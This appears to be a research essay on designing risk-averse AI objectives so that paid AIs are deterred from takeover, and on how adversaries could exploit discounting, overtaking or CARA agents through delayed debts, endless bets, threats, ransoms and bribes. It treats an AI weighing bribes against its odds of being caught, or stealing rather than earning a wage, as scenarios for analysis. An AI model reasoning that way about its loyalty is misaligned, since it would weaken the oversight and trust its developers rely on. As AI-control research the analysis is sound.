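The 98 orders of magnitude are also a less demanding test than they sound. At high stakes, the CARA curve is almost flat for gains and extremely steep for losses, so the right answer is usually the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome. A model can get these questions right by following a simple rule, without having learned the curve. Small gambles test this better. At α = 0.01, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to the agent, so it should choose the gamble over a sure $37 but choose a sure $39 over the gamble.

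### Describing a character instead of showing answers

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to teach models the preference without showing them any gambles in the test format. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula. One copy of each model, the teacher, had this description in its prompt. A second copy answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without the description, and training moved its answers towards what the teacher would have said.

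The experiments used two Qwen and two Gemma models, with between 9 and 31 billion parameters. On the main tests, the character-trained versions did about as well as versions trained directly on the test format. Four other kinds of test changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task. On these, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the versions trained on the test format. With the Gemma models, the older methods did as well as character training or better.

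The older methods failed when the researchers removed the list of options and asked the models to divide a budget freely. Many models trained with these methods answered in the format they had learned and put the entire budget on the gamble. They had apparently learned to answer a certain type of question more than to be cautious.

After character training, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. This error may not matter much for deterring a takeover, but an overly cautious AI may prefer stealing a sure $10 to earning an uncertain wage.

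Descriptions written as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than step-by-step procedures, and adding worked examples usually reduced cooperation. The amount of training mattered more than most of these details.

The training also made all four models prefer immediate reward more strongly, although Dhoot and colleagues had set out to change only their attitude to risk. Forethought assumes in its wage calculation that the AI discounts future payments at 10 percent a year. An AI that became much more impatient would value the same stream of wages less, so developers would have to pay it more per day or sooner.

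## How an adversary can exploit each kind of objective

Someone who knows an agent's objective can design offers that exploit it. Some offers leave the agent worse off by its own standard, while others give it what its objective ranks highest but leave the people it works for worse off. The examples for discounting and overtaking are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the literature. The endless deals and the bets come from philosophers' papers. The threats and rival bids start from Forethought's figures, but the ransoms and bribes are further calculations.

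### Costs that arrive late

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent counts a loss of 10,000 in 1,000 steps as about 0.43 today. An adversary can give it 1 now and take 10,000 later, and the agent considers itself 0.57 better off. A limit on how much it can lose in one step doesn't help, because the adversary can lengthen the delay. In exchange for a single gain of 1 now, the agent will agree to lose 10,000 at every step forever, as long as the losses start at least 1,375 steps from now.

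The adversary needs a way to enforce the debt, since the agent will do almost anything to escape it when it falls due. The adversary must also be more patient than the agent. To a lender with a discount factor of 0.999, the 10,000 is worth about 3,677 today. A designer could forbid long-term debts, but an agent can defer costs in many other ways, such as skipping maintenance.

A hyperbolic discounter will pay to change its plans and then pay again to change them back, which a geometric discounter never does. If the hyperbolic discounter from the earlier choice between one apple and two is due to receive one apple in 30 days, it will pay a hundredth of an apple today to get two apples on day 31 instead. On day 30 it will pay three tenths of an apple to switch back. An adversary who offers both trades keeps both fees, and the discounter is left with the one apple it was originally due, minus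 those fees.

### Small gains that last forever

An overtaking agent would refuse the loan, but it would give up 1,000,000 now for an extra 0.001 per period forever. Its running total would catch up after a billion periods and stay ahead from then on. That is about 32 years if a period is a second, and 2.7 million years if it is a day. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up only about 0.1 for the same gain.

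The agent may pay even if it doesn't believe the promise. Suppose it compares expected running totals and gives the payments a one-in-a-billion chance of going on forever. The expected gain is then 10⁻¹² per period, which makes up for the price after 10¹⁸ periods, so the agent still pays. The adversary can promise small payments as long as they never end, whereas the mugger in Pascal's mugging has to name an enormous reward.

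The attack fails if the agent is sure that the payments have at least a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in each period, because their expected total is then at most about 1. The offer would be worth 1,000,000 only if that chance were below one in a billion. But the attack works if the agent gives any positive probability to payments that never stop.

A long-run average is even easier to exploit. An adversary could take 1,000,000 from the agent at every square-numbered date, forever, without changing its score.

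An adversary can also exploit the pairs that overtaking leaves unranked. Suppose an agent is due to receive C (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) with an extra 0.5 in the first period. Its objective gives it no reason to refuse to swap this for D (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), or to then swap D for plain C. After both swaps, it has lost the extra 0.5 and gained nothing. It can protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse than that.

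### Deals that never pay out

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he repeats this offer every day. Each deal looks good, but if the man accepts them all, he stays in Hell forever.

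Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. Stopping after n deals gives a total of n, so an overtaking agent that considers one deal at a time always accepts another. An agent whose utility is a bounded function of the total, such as w/(|w| + 100), also always accepts, because a higher total always gives it slightly more utility. A discounting agent eventually stops; with a discount factor of 0.99, it accepts 20 deals and then collects its 40 days in Heaven, because two more days at the end are no longer worth the extra wait.

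Arntzenius and colleagues think the man goes wrong by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. Their harder example is an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece never changes whether her total is infinite, so she always does better to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that it is rational for her to take every piece if she decides piece by piece, can't commit herself in advance, and is sure that no choice affects her later ones. They blame her expulsion on her inability to bind herself. Bounding her utility wouldn't prevent the problem, because the pieces all come from one apple and their total value is already limited.

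### McGee's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one against any agent whose utility has no upper limit. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows what the agent wins or loses on each bet, in units of utility.

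| First tails on toss | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | 12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −1 | 0 | 32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | −80 | −1 |
| never | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Every bet has an expected value of 1. Bet 2, for example, has a 50% chance of losing 4 and a 25% chance of winning 12. But the next bet always cancels the win or leaves the agent 1 behind, so an agent that takes every bet loses 1 however the coin lands. The argument only requires that there is always an outcome worth as many units as the next bet needs. *Trust in Bayes* points out that it does not require infinite payoffs or utility that is linear in anything.

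One reply is that nobody can take infinitely many bets. An agent that takes only the first 20 has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 22 million units, which happens if the first tails comes on toss 20. Otherwise it loses 1 unit. This long shot has generous odds, and an agent with unbounded utility has no reason to regret taking it. McGee accepted that mortals never face infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality depended on that.

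Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Dutch books prove nothing when they need infinitely many bets. An agent that can choose the whole set at once should see that taking every bet is worse than taking none, but taking any finite number is better. They also describe a group of people with bounded utilities who face the same problem. If an adversary divides the bets into small ones and offers each to a different person, everyone expects to gain, but the group is sure to lose.

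For Lopez-Wild, the problem is that the stakes are unbounded. The first n bets have an expected value of n, but all of them together are worth −1. This gap can't arise if the agent's running winnings stay within a fixed bound, because the expected value of the whole sequence is then the limit of the expected values along the way. A comment on *Trust in Bayes* attributes the same remedy to McGee. For an agent that maximises expected utility, an upper bound on utility is enough to prevent this kind of sure loss. The group example doesn't contradict this, since the group's combined stakes are unbounded.

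The reply about infinitely many bets also fails against another case from Arntzenius and colleagues, which needs only two trades. Two lottery tickets, A and B, each pay a power of 2, and one always pays twice as much as the other. The probabilities are set so that, whatever either ticket pays, the other pays at least a seventh more on average. An agent with unbounded utility will pay a cent to swap A for B and then another cent to swap B for A, ending up with its original ticket and two cents less. If the prizes had an upper limit, whoever held the largest one would know that the other ticket paid half as much, and neither ticket would be better on average.

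### Threats

CARA utility has an upper limit, which prevents McGee's sure loss, but it has no lower limit, which leaves the agent open to threats. In Forethought's paperclip example, where α is 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units outweighs any gain. For an agent with a total of 0, that chance lowers expected utility by about 4.85, while no gain can raise it by more than 1.

An adversary could use the same figures to set a ransom. The agent would pay up to 177 units to remove the threat, although its expected loss is only 0.00002 units. If the agent finds the threat less credible, the adversary can threaten a larger loss. For a threat that is a tenth as credible to have the same effect, the threatened loss has to be ten times as large with linear utility, but only about 230 units larger with CARA.

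A lower limit on utility prevents this escalation. An agent with the utility function w/(|w| + 100), where w is its total, would give up at most a millionth of a unit from a total of 0 to remove a one-in-100-million chance of any loss. But a lower limit makes an agent reckless when things are going very badly. This function also makes the agent's choices depend on what it already has.

Keeping CARA but capping losses at the agent's wealth works less well. An agent with $5,000 would still pay about $3,158 to remove a one-in-100-million chance of losing everything, because its last few thousand dollars add almost nothing to its utility. With the utility function w/(w + 100), where w is wealth, it would pay about a quarter of a cent.

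The agent could instead follow a policy of never giving in. An adversary who knows this has less reason to make threats, especially if carrying them out would leave the adversary worse off. But once someone has made a threat, giving in may have the higher expected utility, so the agent must be able to commit to the policy in advance. The policy also fails to deter people who don't know about it or who would carry out the threat anyway. An adversary can get around it by offering protection from a danger that somebody else poses. A CARA agent would pay the same 177 units for that insurance, and a rule against giving in to threats doesn't apply to buying it.

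Developers can also counter a threat with one of their own. Suppose an AI cares only about its own money. If it refuses to help an adversary, there is a 2 percent chance that the adversary will destroy everything it has. If it helps, there is a 5 percent chance that its developer will find out and take everything away, so it refuses. Developers will often have this advantage, because they can watch the AI more closely than an outsider can, and they can stop its salary more easily than an outsider can destroy a data centre. The AI also has to consider that the threat may be a test.

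This defence is weaker if the AI cares about something besides its pay. An adversary could threaten to create thousands of the red paperclips the AI hates and then destroy everything the AI could use to make up for them. The developer could no longer use money to reduce the AI's loss, and few developers would consider it ethical to make a similar threat.

### Rival bidders

Someone could also try to buy the AI's help. Forethought argues that risk aversion makes this harder, because the AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. It prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 from its developer to a 50 percent chance of the universe from anyone. It also has reasons to trust its developer more than a stranger, since the developer can make public commitments and build a record of paying, while a stranger may break a promise or be part of a test.

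Critics of the proposal worry that such an AI would be easy to manipulate because so little money satisfies it. If the AI thinks a rival has a 60 percent chance of paying and the developer only a 51 percent chance, then at α = 0.01 a bribe of $190 beats any salary the developer can offer. Risk aversion therefore favours whichever side the AI trusts more, and a developer that has broken promises to its models could lose to a fairly poor rival.

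Money the AI already has gives better protection against bribes. If it is sure of keeping $394 by staying loyal, and would lose everything if caught taking a bribe, it will refuse a bribe of any size when the chance of being caught is above about 2 percent. With $800, a chance of about one in 3,000 is enough. This is a reason to pay more than the minimum, but it also makes threats more attractive to an adversary, because an AI with $800 can gain almost nothing from a bribe but can still lose nearly all of its utility.

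### Which offers work

The table assumes that the agent starts with a total of 0 and considers one offer at a time. The discounting agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit on what it can gain or lose at each step. The overtaking agent compares expected running totals and has no such limit. The other two agents don't discount.

| Offer | Discounting | Overtaking | CARA, α = 0.01, no limit on losses | w/(\|w\| + 100) |
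|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 now, lose 10,000 in 1,000 steps | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pay 1,000,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of 0.001 per step forever | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| One more day in Hell for two more in Heaven | Stops after 20 deals | Never stops | Never stops | Never stops |
| McGee's endless bets | No sure loss | Sure loss | No sure loss | No sure loss |
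| Ransom to remove a one-in-100-million chance of a loss as large as the adversary likes | At most a millionth of the largest one-step loss | No limit | No limit | At most a millionth of a unit |
| A 50 percent chance of a vast fortune instead of a 51 percent chance of $394 | Takes the fortune | Takes the fortune | Keeps the $394 | Takes the fortune, unless the developer offers more than $5,000 |
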